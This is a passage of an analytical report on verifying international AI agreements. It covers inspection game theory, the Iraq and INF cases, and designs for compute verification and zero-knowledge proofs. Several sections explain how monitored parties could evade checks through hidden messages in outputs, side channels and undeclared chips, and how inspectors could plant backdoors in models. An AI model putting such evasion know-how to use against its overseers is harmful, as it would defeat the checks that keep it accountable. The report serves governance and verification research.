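A's restraint would be good evidence of defensive intent if a hostile intruder had to act at once. Suppose B was about to move the model to an isolated network that A could no longer reach, and that 60% of hostile rivals would therefore have broken in and altered it before the move, compared with still 3% of defensive rivals. If B could be sure that A had changed nothing, its estimate that A was hostile would fall from 10% to between 5% and 6%. But in most cases restraint is much weaker evidence, because a hostile intruder can copy the model first and decide what to do later.

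Even if B correctly concludes that A is peaceful, A keeps what it took. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a peaceful rival turns hostile, and that the copy stays useful for three years. The chance that A is hostile at some point while the copy is useful is then

1 − 0.9 × 0.95³ ≈ 23%,

more than twice B's estimate of the chance that A is hostile today.

B can shorten the copy's useful life by retraining or replacing its own model, but doing so takes the same resources whether or not A meant harm.

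## Agreed inspections and the trade-off between transparency and security

An inspection B has agreed to is less alarming than a covert intrusion, because B can watch the inspectors and limit what they touch. But the inspectors will remember what they saw, and A could use that knowledge against B if relations worsen.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off, because the access that proves B is keeping an agreement can also expose B to attack. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both save money by agreeing on the outcome they would have reached anyway. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side look wherever it likes, so an explanation must also account for why states so often refuse to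 do this.

### A model of an inspection deal

Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model has two states, which they also call A and B. A monitors, and B might arm. In each period, they divide something both want, worth 1 in total:

1. A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. "Conflict" can mean a war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms race, and it ends the game.
2. B chooses whether to be open or closed to inspection, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
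3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the attempt succeeds, both sides know at once, and B can demand a larger share from then on. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. A never gets a false alarm.

For two AI rivals, arming might mean training a model that their agreement forbids.

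What each side would get from a conflict depends on whether B has newly armed and whether it is open to inspection. B does best if it has newly armed. If it hasn't, B does no better when open to inspection than when closed, and A does no worse, because inspectors may have found B's weak points. This difference between open and closed creates the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this difference, some level of inspection always makes a deal possible, however tempting it is for B to cheat.

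In a deal, B doesn't arm, and A gives it a larger share in return. The deal has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, B must not gain by arming in secret while the inspectors are there:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − P)

Here δ is how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now, and S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict. N is what B gets once armed, and P is what B gets if A catches it. The left side is B's expected loss from the deal ending, either because the attempt succeeds or because A detects it. The right side is B's expected gain from trying.

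Under the security requirement, neither side must gain by breaking the deal openly. A could attack while B is still open, and B could shut out the inspectors and then arm:

E + [λN + (1 − λ)C − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E is what A would get by attacking B while B is open to inspection, and C is what B gets if it has closed itself to inspection and failed to arm. The bracketed term is the least B will accept to keep the deal. For the deal to hold, the two sides' demands can't add up to more than there is to share.

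### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A and B have 1 unit to share each period, and a payoff next period is worth 90% of the same payoff now, so the total to share over all periods is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.5 and succeeds half the time. (Coe and Vaynman assume a lower chance of success in any one period, but a half keeps the arithmetic simple.) If B is closed, A detects a failed attempt 10% of the time. A conflict would give A 4.5 and B 4, and destroy the remaining 1.5. Once armed, B would get 7 from a conflict.

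A condition in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix implies that A and B end up in conflict without a deal. B could expect about 4.8 from trying to arm until it succeeded, and A won't accept less than 4.5, so together they would need about 9.3. But B's attempts would use up about 0.9 on average, leaving only 9.1 to share.

A deal would save the 1.5 that conflict destroys. A can offer B at most 5.5, since it would rather fight than keep less than 4.5. If B stays closed, even that offer fails. Honesty is worth 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 to B from the next period on, while one secret attempt to arm is worth

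−0.5 + 0.9 × [0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5.5)] ≈ 5.06.

If A's chance of detecting a failed attempt rises to about 0.26, B no longer gains by cheating. Any higher chance also works, as long as the inspectors learn nothing else useful.

Now suppose that inspection leaks. For every unit that openness adds to the chance of detection, one unit of conflict value moves from B to A. Raising detection from 0.1 to 0.6 would then move 0.5, so that a conflict would give A 5 and B 3.5. A deal is possible only if detection lies between about 0.58 and 0.66:

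| Conflict value that moves to A per unit of added detection | Lowest detection that deters cheating | Highest detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | Any | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | Any | Yes |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.66 | Barely |
| 2 | None is enough | 0.38 | No |

Leakage lowers the amount of inspection B can safely allow and raises the amount A needs. A won't stay in a deal that gives it less than it could take by exploiting what its inspectors have learned, so it has to keep a larger share. That leaves less to reward B for honesty, so B is more tempted to cheat, and A needs a better chance of catching it. At two units, each extra bit of inspection does more to shrink B's reward than to deter B, so no amount of inspection is enough to keep B honest.

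In this example, no deal is possible once leakage reaches about 1.05 units. The model assumes that both sides know all these numbers, but real rivals couldn't measure leakage nearly that precisely. They would have to guess how much the inspectors had learned, and they could easily disagree.

For an AI system, the leakage depends on which claim A is checking. It is fairly small if A only counts B's chips, and probably largest if A wants to rule out a hidden objective, because A would then ask for nearly every kind of access.

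The faster B can arm, and the more it gains by doing so, the better A's monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than equally important cyber weapons, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. A forbidden training run falls somewhere in between, because it needs a large building but can look like a permitted run from outside.

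### Inspections and spying in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations body called UNSCOM inspected Iraq to make sure it gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. American officials took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

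Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections mainly to protect himself. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them, but inspectors who walked through them would also learn how he was guarded. The Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes, also handled his personal security. Most of the visits Iraq blocked were to sites like these. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

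He had good reason to worry. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between the security services. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the material about weapons and kept other material for itself. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, written in early 1999, cites press reports that the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. American officials replied that Iraq was to blame, because the same organisations guarded both the weapons and the regime.

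A second operation went further. UNSCOM needed equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that the American technicians who installed this equipment in 1996 hid antennas in it to listen to Iraqi commanders. This had nothing to do with banned weapons. American spokesmen refused to comment on the report, and UNSCOM's current and former heads said they knew nothing about it.

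Some other claims are less certain. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, wrote that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. According to CBS News, he didn't prove everything he claimed. UNSCOM also eavesdropped itself. Time reported that Ritter obtained scanners from Israel's intelligence agency, and that inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks to listen to security units.

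Iraq also acted in bad faith. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that until 1995 Iraq insisted its biological weapons research was purely defensive. It also spied on UN staff, confiscated inspectors' documents and sabotaged monitoring equipment. The United States learned about parts of the earlier weapons programmes only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. American officials therefore had reason to suspect that Iraq was still hiding something.

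The evidence that Iraq feared the inspections is strong, because it includes conversations that nobody expected outsiders to hear. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have allowed full inspections and the war wouldn't have happened. This is harder to establish, because it assumes that the United States would have been satisfied with a disarmed Saddam after spending years trying to remove him.

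The case shows how A could misread a refusal by B. B might keep A's inspectors away from a group of machines because they also run B's air defences, and A might conclude that the forbidden model is there. American officials made this kind of mistake about Iraq, even though some of their own analysts had pointed out that the country might be protecting its regime.

UNSCOM was also an attempt at one of the remedies Coe and Vaynman discuss, a third party that sees everything but reports only whether the inspected state is complying. This works only if both rivals trust the third party to be impartial and to keep their secrets. UNSCOM relied partly on experts and equipment lent by governments, and in 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. That might have reduced the problem, but an AI inspectorate would struggle to follow this advice, since many of the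 people who know how to test advanced models work for the companies or states it would inspect.

### Deals that avoided the trade-off

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Each could check the others' warships without inspections, since a battleship takes years to build, usually in the open. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain objected because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. An inspection would have revealed this "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of the navy called it, and shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

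Britain was afraid of revealing weakness. B might have the same fear if its model is worse than A believes, since A's overestimate may help deter an attack. So an honest inspection could hurt even a rival that has built nothing forbidden.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) is Coe and Vaynman's best example of a trade-off that negotiators reduced. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites couldn't keep track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, believing the Americans would use the inspections to study its other weapons. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American stealth technology, radar and factories, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal.

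In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for much less. Its inspectors would have close access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides knew this would miss some violations. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

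The inspections were narrowed, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, so the treaty can't show how much narrower inspections alone would achieve between rivals who were as hostile as before. The history does support the claim that inspections were an obstacle, since the negotiators kept arguing about them after agreeing which missiles to ban.

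Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important cases, but it may not have caused all of that spending, since some of these rivals might have kept arming even if inspections had been harmless.

### Distinguishability and integration

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. (Jervis used a similar variable for offensive and defensive weapons.) If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it widely, an inspector who looks closely will see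 many other secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: states rely on spying or on tightly limited inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: states need close inspections but can accept them | Cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology: the "dead zone", where deals usually fail |

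A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nuclear inspectors need to see inside. These inspections are possible because they reveal little about the country's tanks, ships or other industries.

In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. The same algorithms can manage a company's deliveries or coordinate a swarm of attack drones. To check a model's purpose, inspectors would need to see its design, training data and how its owner uses it, which could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets.

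This view seems right for models but too pessimistic for the machines that train them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) puts large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can partly observe a cluster, but it may handle scientific research, commercial products and military work, so an inspector who asks what its chips are doing may learn about all three.

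A state can change how easily others can tell its military technology from its civilian technology. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Later the Soviets moved the missiles into underground silos, and the two became easy to tell apart from above. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the 1972 arms deal, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the missiles becoming distinguishable from space rockets. Either way, the United States and the Soviet Union could limit missiles without inspecting each other's bases.

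States could try something similar with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less that doesn't concern them. This would reduce integration, at least physically. It would be expensive for B if its data centres already do both kinds of work.

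Vaynman and Volpe propose instead to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that required military AI to carry recognisable signs, such as watermarks, different hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products, or to keep access to valuable markets.

The cartel would make honestly marked military systems easier to recognise. It would do less about a state that leaves the signs off a secret system, and inspectors looking for such a system would again face the trade-off between transparency and security. The cartel also wouldn't resolve A's original fear that B's model could break into other people's software, since a model sold for civilian use might be able to do that just as well as a military one.

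### Daley's feedback loop

As technology improves, better analysis could get more evidence of compliance from less access, but Daley warns that it can also get more secrets from the same data. A series of simple reports that B's chips stayed below an agreed limit might reveal how often B runs experiments or how reliable its computers are. A could combine the reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and could also store them and analyse them again in five years with a better AI.

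Daley examines this trade-off in an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance, and a joint technical body would compare records of chip use with lists of known chips. If the records looked wrong, the body could ask to visit a site. The agreement would only give each side warning of the other's progress, without limiting what either could build.

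Even this modest agreement could set off a loop:

1. B fears that A will learn too much from the data, so B restricts the data.
2. With less data, A is less certain that B is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in A's government point to the uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes B more afraid of spying.

Politicians matter at the third step because no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the science didn't establish that seven inspections were enough and three too few. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground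 tests.

Opponents of a deal can also use a real technical problem to block it. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. For AI, the equivalent might be splitting a training run among many small sites. An opponent could describe every such trick as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

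In the worked example, too, inspection causes leakage, which increases the amount of inspection A needs. A new method of analysis makes a deal easier if it raises the chance of detection more than it raises leakage. If leakage grows faster, even a small change can rule a deal out. In the example, no level of inspection works at 1.1 units of leakage per unit of detection instead of 1.

Daley bases the loop on historical cases and doesn't measure its strength. The INF talks suggest that it can also work in reverse. The United States lowered its demands once it realised that it would have to accept the same inspections. If A must give B's inspectors the same access to its laboratories that it demands to B's, A has a reason to ask for less. But equal access doesn't help if one side has much more to hide. Coe and Vaynman show, in a version of the model where both sides inspect each other, that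 no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for even one side.

Daley's main proposal for slowing the loop is filterability. A monitoring channel is filterable if it can separate information about B's compliance from B's other secrets, and if B can check for itself what the channel collected, kept and passed on. An inspectors' promise to ignore what they aren't supposed to see isn't enough. The radio intercepts in Iraq would have failed both tests, because messages about weapons and messages about Saddam's security came from the same organisations, and Iraq had no way of knowing which ones the Americans kept.

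Nobody knows whether filterability is achievable for a large data centre when the inspector is a hostile state. Daley calls it a conjecture. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but under a whole inspection regime a rival would get answers to many questions over many years and could combine them. A filter also has no effect on what A's spies learn elsewhere.

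Daley also wants independent experts to test how well particular methods of cheating would work, and to publish the uncertainty without explaining how to cheat. Scientists did this kind of joint testing for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. AI changes too fast for that, so the parties would need shorter tests and would have to revise them often.

These measures can help only if both sides want an agreement. The side that is ahead has little reason to disclose its progress if it expects its lead to become permanent. An agreement also has to reveal violations early enough for the other side to respond. If A learns about a forbidden training run only after B has finished the model and copied it elsewhere, A can no longer prevent the outcome it feared.

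### When inspectors could also change the system

In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors are dangerous because of what they learn. An inspector of an AI system may also be able to change it, for example by planting a backdoor. The simplest way to model this is as additional leakage, since tampering also makes a conflict go better for A and worse for B. Suppose information alone moves 0.5 units of conflict value per unit of detection, which allows a deal in the worked example. If the chance to tamper moves another 0.6, the total is 1.1 and no deal is possible.

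This understates the problem, because tampering also gives A a way to cheat in secret. In the basic model only B can do that, while A can break the deal only in the open. Suppose that A's inspectors learn nothing useful but could plant a backdoor that would raise A's payoff to 6.5 if B didn't notice it. If B catches them, the deal ends and A gets 4.5. Let σ be the chance that B catches them. A will leave the model alone only if its payoff from the deal is at least

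4.5σ + 6.5(1 − σ).

If A detects 60% of B's failed attempts to arm, B needs a payoff of at least 5.18 to stay honest, which leaves at most 4.82 for A. B would then have to catch at least 84% of A's attempts to tamper. Even if A's monitoring were perfect, B would still have to catch about 72%. The deal now depends on B's ability to detect tampering by inspectors as well as their ability to detect arming.

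Tampering also makes it harder for B to protect itself by ending inspections. In the model, once B shuts out the inspectors, a conflict would go as if they had never come. This assumption is optimistic if A has a copy of the weights, and wrong if A has left a backdoor, which stays in B's AI until B finds it or trains it away. B therefore has to be confident about the arrangements before the first visit, because cancelling later visits might not undo the damage.

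An inspector who can alter files can also plant evidence. Coe and Vaynman assume that A never gets a false alarm, and say that a modest number wouldn't change their results much. But as false alarms become more common, deals become harder to sustain, because A may punish B even if B complies. If A's inspectors had write access, A could invent a violation as an excuse to end the deal. B could also blame the inspectors for a real violation, and outsiders might not know whom to believe.

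Tampering with the weights is easier to detect than spying. B can't find out what an inspector has memorised, but it could find any change to the weights by checking them against a cryptographic commitment made before the visit. For the weights alone, σ could then be close to 1.

B also has to check the equipment that inspectors bring. The technicians in Baghdad hid their antennas in UNSCOM's own devices, so they didn't need to touch anything of Iraq's. Filterability covers what such a device sends out, but B would also need a guarantee that the device can't change anything on B's machines. A would also want to know that B hadn't tampered with the device, as Iraq did with some of UNSCOM's.

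## Inspection systems designed to leave no way to tamper

If an inspection could give A an answer and nothing else, A couldn't use it to subvert B's AI. Several groups are trying to design a system that does this. It would have to meet four requirements:

1. A can't alter B's AI.
2. A learns only the answer that both sides have agreed to reveal, which is the aim of Daley's filterability.
3. B can't fool A.
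4. Both sides can trust the equipment, even if one of them made it.

Each requirement is easy to meet at the expense of the others. B could protect itself completely by giving A only a written statement that it complies, and A could be almost certain whether B complies if it ran B's data centre itself.

Most of the designs rely on cryptographic commitments to both the model and a record of everything it does. A can't read the record, but it would notice if B changed an entry later. A then picks entries at random, and computers re-run the recorded work to check whether the record is accurate.

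### One inspection from start to finish

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes such a system for rival states. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Cankaya published it partly to find its flaws. The paper assumes, as a worst case, that B's government and companies work together to break the agreement in secret, and that A's work together to steal B's weights, code and data.

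Suppose the agreement lets B run only models on an approved list, and forbids B to use them for attacks on other people's software. An engineer at B asks a model to find flaws in a program. The system records the request as follows:

1. The request reaches a group of B's chips over an optical fibre, and the answer leaves over the same fibre. A network tap, a device that copies whatever crosses a link, copies both of them along with all the other traffic.
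2. The tap calculates a short code, called a hash, from each batch of traffic. This is the cryptographic commitment. The tap doesn't add the time, because someone could hide a message in the last digits of a timestamp.
3. A splitter sends the hash to both sides. B calculates the same hash from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. B stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of traffic contained.

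A now has a code that it can't turn back into the request. Two weeks later, A happens to select that code for checking. The check takes place in an isolated facility inside B's data centre. A, B and a third party have each supplied a small cluster for the facility, which may be no bigger than three racks of computers.

5. A sends its selection into the facility over a link that carries signals in only one direction.
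6. B supplies the traffic behind the selected codes, along with the model and settings it says it used. Each cluster confirms that the traffic matches the codes.
7. Each cluster re-runs the request and compares the result with the answer on record. Programs, possibly including AI models, then judge whether the agreement allows this use.
8. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves over a link that both sides can watch.

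If the engineer was repairing B's own software, A learns only that the codes it selected passed. If the engineer was preparing an attack, A learns the codes of the suspicious traffic from the verdict but does not see the traffic itself.

B fails the check outright if it can't produce traffic that matches a code. If the re-run gives a different answer from the one on record, B may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the facility and the two sides investigate.

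Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for either side to secure fully. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a much simpler computer that its owner can trust. The simple computer sends the powerful chips the request but not the answer B recorded, then compares their answer with B's. Sabotaged chips can't fake a match because they never receive B's answer.

### If the inspecting party is malicious

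A's engineers may have built the taps and one of the clusters, and all of this equipment handles B's secrets. American technicians were in a similar position in Baghdad when they reportedly hid antennas in the inspectors' equipment. Cankaya's main defence is to show B everything that A's devices send out. A tap should send only hashes, all of which B can calculate, so B would notice any extra data.

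A dishonest tap could also signal by varying the timing of the hashes or the properties of the light. B can prevent this with a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal and then, after a random delay, back into fresh light. But B's relay might change the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the relay's output back to A's device, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

With this arrangement, neither side has to trust the other's chips. The only parts that both must trust are simple physical ones, such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. Chips are much harder to check. Researchers have sabotaged a chip during manufacture by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.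 Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

A's cluster could still leak information by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, which would block the result and tell A one bit. A couldn't steal a model with 13 billion 16-bit weights this way, because the model takes up 208 billion bits. But it could steal a 256-bit encryption key in 256 rounds, with a wrong verdict in about half of them. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

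The paper covers sabotage in less detail because its malicious inspecting party wants to steal B's secrets, not change B's model. The design still protects the model fairly well. A's instructions go only to the isolated facility, so if A's cluster corrupted the model there, it would corrupt only a copy. A tap that only receives some of the light from a fibre can't send anything to B's chips.

Two other parts of the design are less safe. One is the "active warden" that Cankaya wants on each monitored link, a device that rewrites parts of the traffic to remove any messages B has hidden in its timing or addressing. Because it can rewrite traffic, it might also be able to corrupt or block it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a related design, has processors from both sides check each other's work at this point on the link. The other part is an optional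 test that fills a machine's memory with random data to prove that nothing else is stored there. This could give A's data a way into B's machines.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that monitoring devices could have hidden functions for sabotage. They suggest that B scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and keep the devices off the internet so that A can't send a command to many of them at once.

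B would probably catch a clumsy attack, and A would lose a great deal if caught. But Cankaya points out that A could build a replica of the whole system and practise on it in secret. A would then use only an attack that had worked reliably on the replica.

### How B could try to fool the system

The easiest way to break the agreement is to use machines that A doesn't know about. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of the design, a reader objects that the two sides would at least need a way of tracking chips that both trust. Cankaya agrees that this is very important but leaves it out of the design, treating it as more a political problem than a technical one, so A would have to look for hidden data centres by other means.

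On machines that A does monitor, B could hide messages in ordinary answers. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. When another computer re-runs the same request, it may get slightly different numbers and occasionally choose a different word. If A accepts near matches to allow for this, B can send a message by choosing among the acceptable answers.

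*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a way to prevent this. B can make an exact re-run possible, without slowing the original work, by recording the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has written an emulator that imitates the rounding of AI chips on ordinary processors and has used it to reproduce the work of Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

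Emulation may be too slow for wide use. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips takes about 10,000 times as much computing as using them. At that rate, re-running 1% of B's work would take 100 times as much computing as all of the original work. Cankaya's emulator may turn out to need less, since nobody has yet tried to make it fast. The clusters could also re-run the work on real AI chips, paired with simpler computers as described above.

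*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes limiting hidden messages instead of eliminating them. The better a permitted computation can predict each word that leaves B's machines, the less room there is to hide results from forbidden work in those words.

B could also try to get information past the taps by radio, sound or power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* recommends accepting a few kilobits a second of possible leakage, since preventing all of it would cost far more. At 5 kilobits a second, B would need about 16 months to move the 13-billion-weight model in the earlier example. The same channel could carry about 100 words of plain text a second, which is far too little for the output of a busy data centre but may be enough to direct a cyberattack.

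### What random checks catch

If the system checks a random share s of B's workloads, and v of them break the agreement, the chance that it selects at least one violation is

1 − (1 − s)ᵛ.

At a sampling rate of 1%, 300 forbidden workloads give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That is also the chance of catching B if the system recognises every violation it selects. It might not, since B can disguise an attack as a security test. The chance of catching B then falls:

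| Forbidden workloads | System recognises every violation it selects | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A may not need a 95% chance of catching B. Cankaya assumes that B wants to keep its cheating secret, so the agreement deters B if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what B would lose if caught, is greater than what B expects to gain. If B would lose more than four times what it could gain, a 25% chance is enough. At 1% sampling, the chance of catching B reaches 25% when B runs 29 forbidden workloads, provided the system recognises them.

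By the same calculation, if 1% of B's workloads are forbidden and A checks 300 of them, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The total number of workloads doesn't matter, so A doesn't need to do more checks if B's data centre is larger. Cankaya regards this as a major advantage of sampling.

Checking a small sample is less of an advantage if a few violations could do serious harm. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If A checks 3,000 of these and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% were forbidden, but that could still be 17 million requests. If B had made only 300 forbidden requests that day, the chance that A checked any of them would be about 1 in 19,000. To check 1% of the requests, A would have to re-run 170 million a day.

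Random checks are therefore good at catching violations that take a lot of computing, such as a large training run, but much worse at catching a cyberattack that takes a few hundred requests, which is closer to what A originally feared.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose that one honest re-run in a million fails because of a hardware fault. A would get about 170 false alarms a day if it made 170 million checks a day, but only about one a year if it made 3,000 a day. Cankaya worries that the checks will stop deterring B if it can blame any mismatch on a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if A treats every malfunction as cheating. The two sides would have to study typical faults before the checks began and agree on how to investigate them.

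### Six ways to check a rival's computing

Baker and colleagues include network taps in a larger scheme of six verification layers. The scheme covers only large-scale AI work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so B would have to get past all six to cheat without being caught. The last column of the table lists ways a malicious A might misuse each layer.

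| Layer | How A checks | Main weakness | How A might misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | B's chips keep signed records of what they run | Researchers have often broken such features | A's companies could build in a hidden flaw |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, and trusted computers compare it with what B declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | A tap could leak data or disrupt traffic |
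| Analogue sensors | Power meters and other sensors show how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers re-run part of the work | The readings are imprecise | A sensor could contain spying equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | B's staff report violations | Loyal staff may keep quiet | A could recruit staff as spies |
| Interviews | Inspectors question B's staff | Staff may lie | Questions could draw out other secrets |
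| National intelligence | A's spies and hackers look for violations | Nobody knows how much they would find | Hackers could subvert whatever they reach |

The layers differ a lot in strength. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work a power meter could miss on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machines' declared capacity. A schedule designed to evade the meter could hide at least 41%. Under the tightest restrictions studied, with the inspecting party also able to re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that still equals the capacity of 5,900 chips, which counts as large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition.

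National intelligence includes hacking, so it brings back the cybersecurity dilemma. Baker and colleagues describe it as more adversarial than the other layers, but they keep it because it can work without B's cooperation. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned about nuclear violations from national spy agencies.

A would still want its spies even if the taps worked perfectly, because taps reveal nothing about data centres that B hasn't declared. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider intelligence crucial for finding such sites, but doubt that spying could give a state reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute. Neither spying nor agreed inspection can therefore fully replace the other.

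With a good inspection system, A would no longer have to copy B's weights to find out how B was using its declared machines. A would mainly need to know whether B had undeclared machines, which it could investigate through chip sales, satellite images and power use. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would leave even less for spies to do.

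But if agreed inspections give peaceful rivals most of what they need, fewer of them will break in, so B will have more reason to fear that any intruder who does go near its weights is hostile.

### What zero-knowledge proofs add

In Cankaya's isolated facility, A's cluster has to handle B's model and data. With a zero-knowledge proof, it wouldn't have to. B would prove that it has some secret data w for which

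C(x, w) = y,

where C is a program that both sides know, x is the input and y is the result. For an AI model, w would include the weights. A would learn that the statement was true and nothing else about w.

This protects B's secrets very well, and A can check the proof on its own computer. Cankaya would replace the isolated facility with such proofs if they became practical. B would still need taps, because a proof that one answer is correct doesn't show that B has declared all its work.

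The proofs are slow. Cankaya cites a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, adding 100 chips to the fleet of 200,000 could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, A could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were forbidden. The overhead is small, but that limit still allows almost 5 million forbidden requests a day. Cankaya estimates that each proof would require ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, if the trend seen in smaller models continues.

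The proofs work with whole numbers, so rounding may make the result B proves differ slightly from the one its chips produced. Nobody has yet put an exact emulation of the chips inside a proof. Most current systems also hide the model's weights but reveal its architecture, such as how many layers it has.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves a more basic limit. In general, no zero-knowledge proof can cover a check that depends on something outside the computation, such as a human expert's judgement or a laboratory experiment, which the paper calls an oracle. This holds even if both sides have far more time than the check takes.

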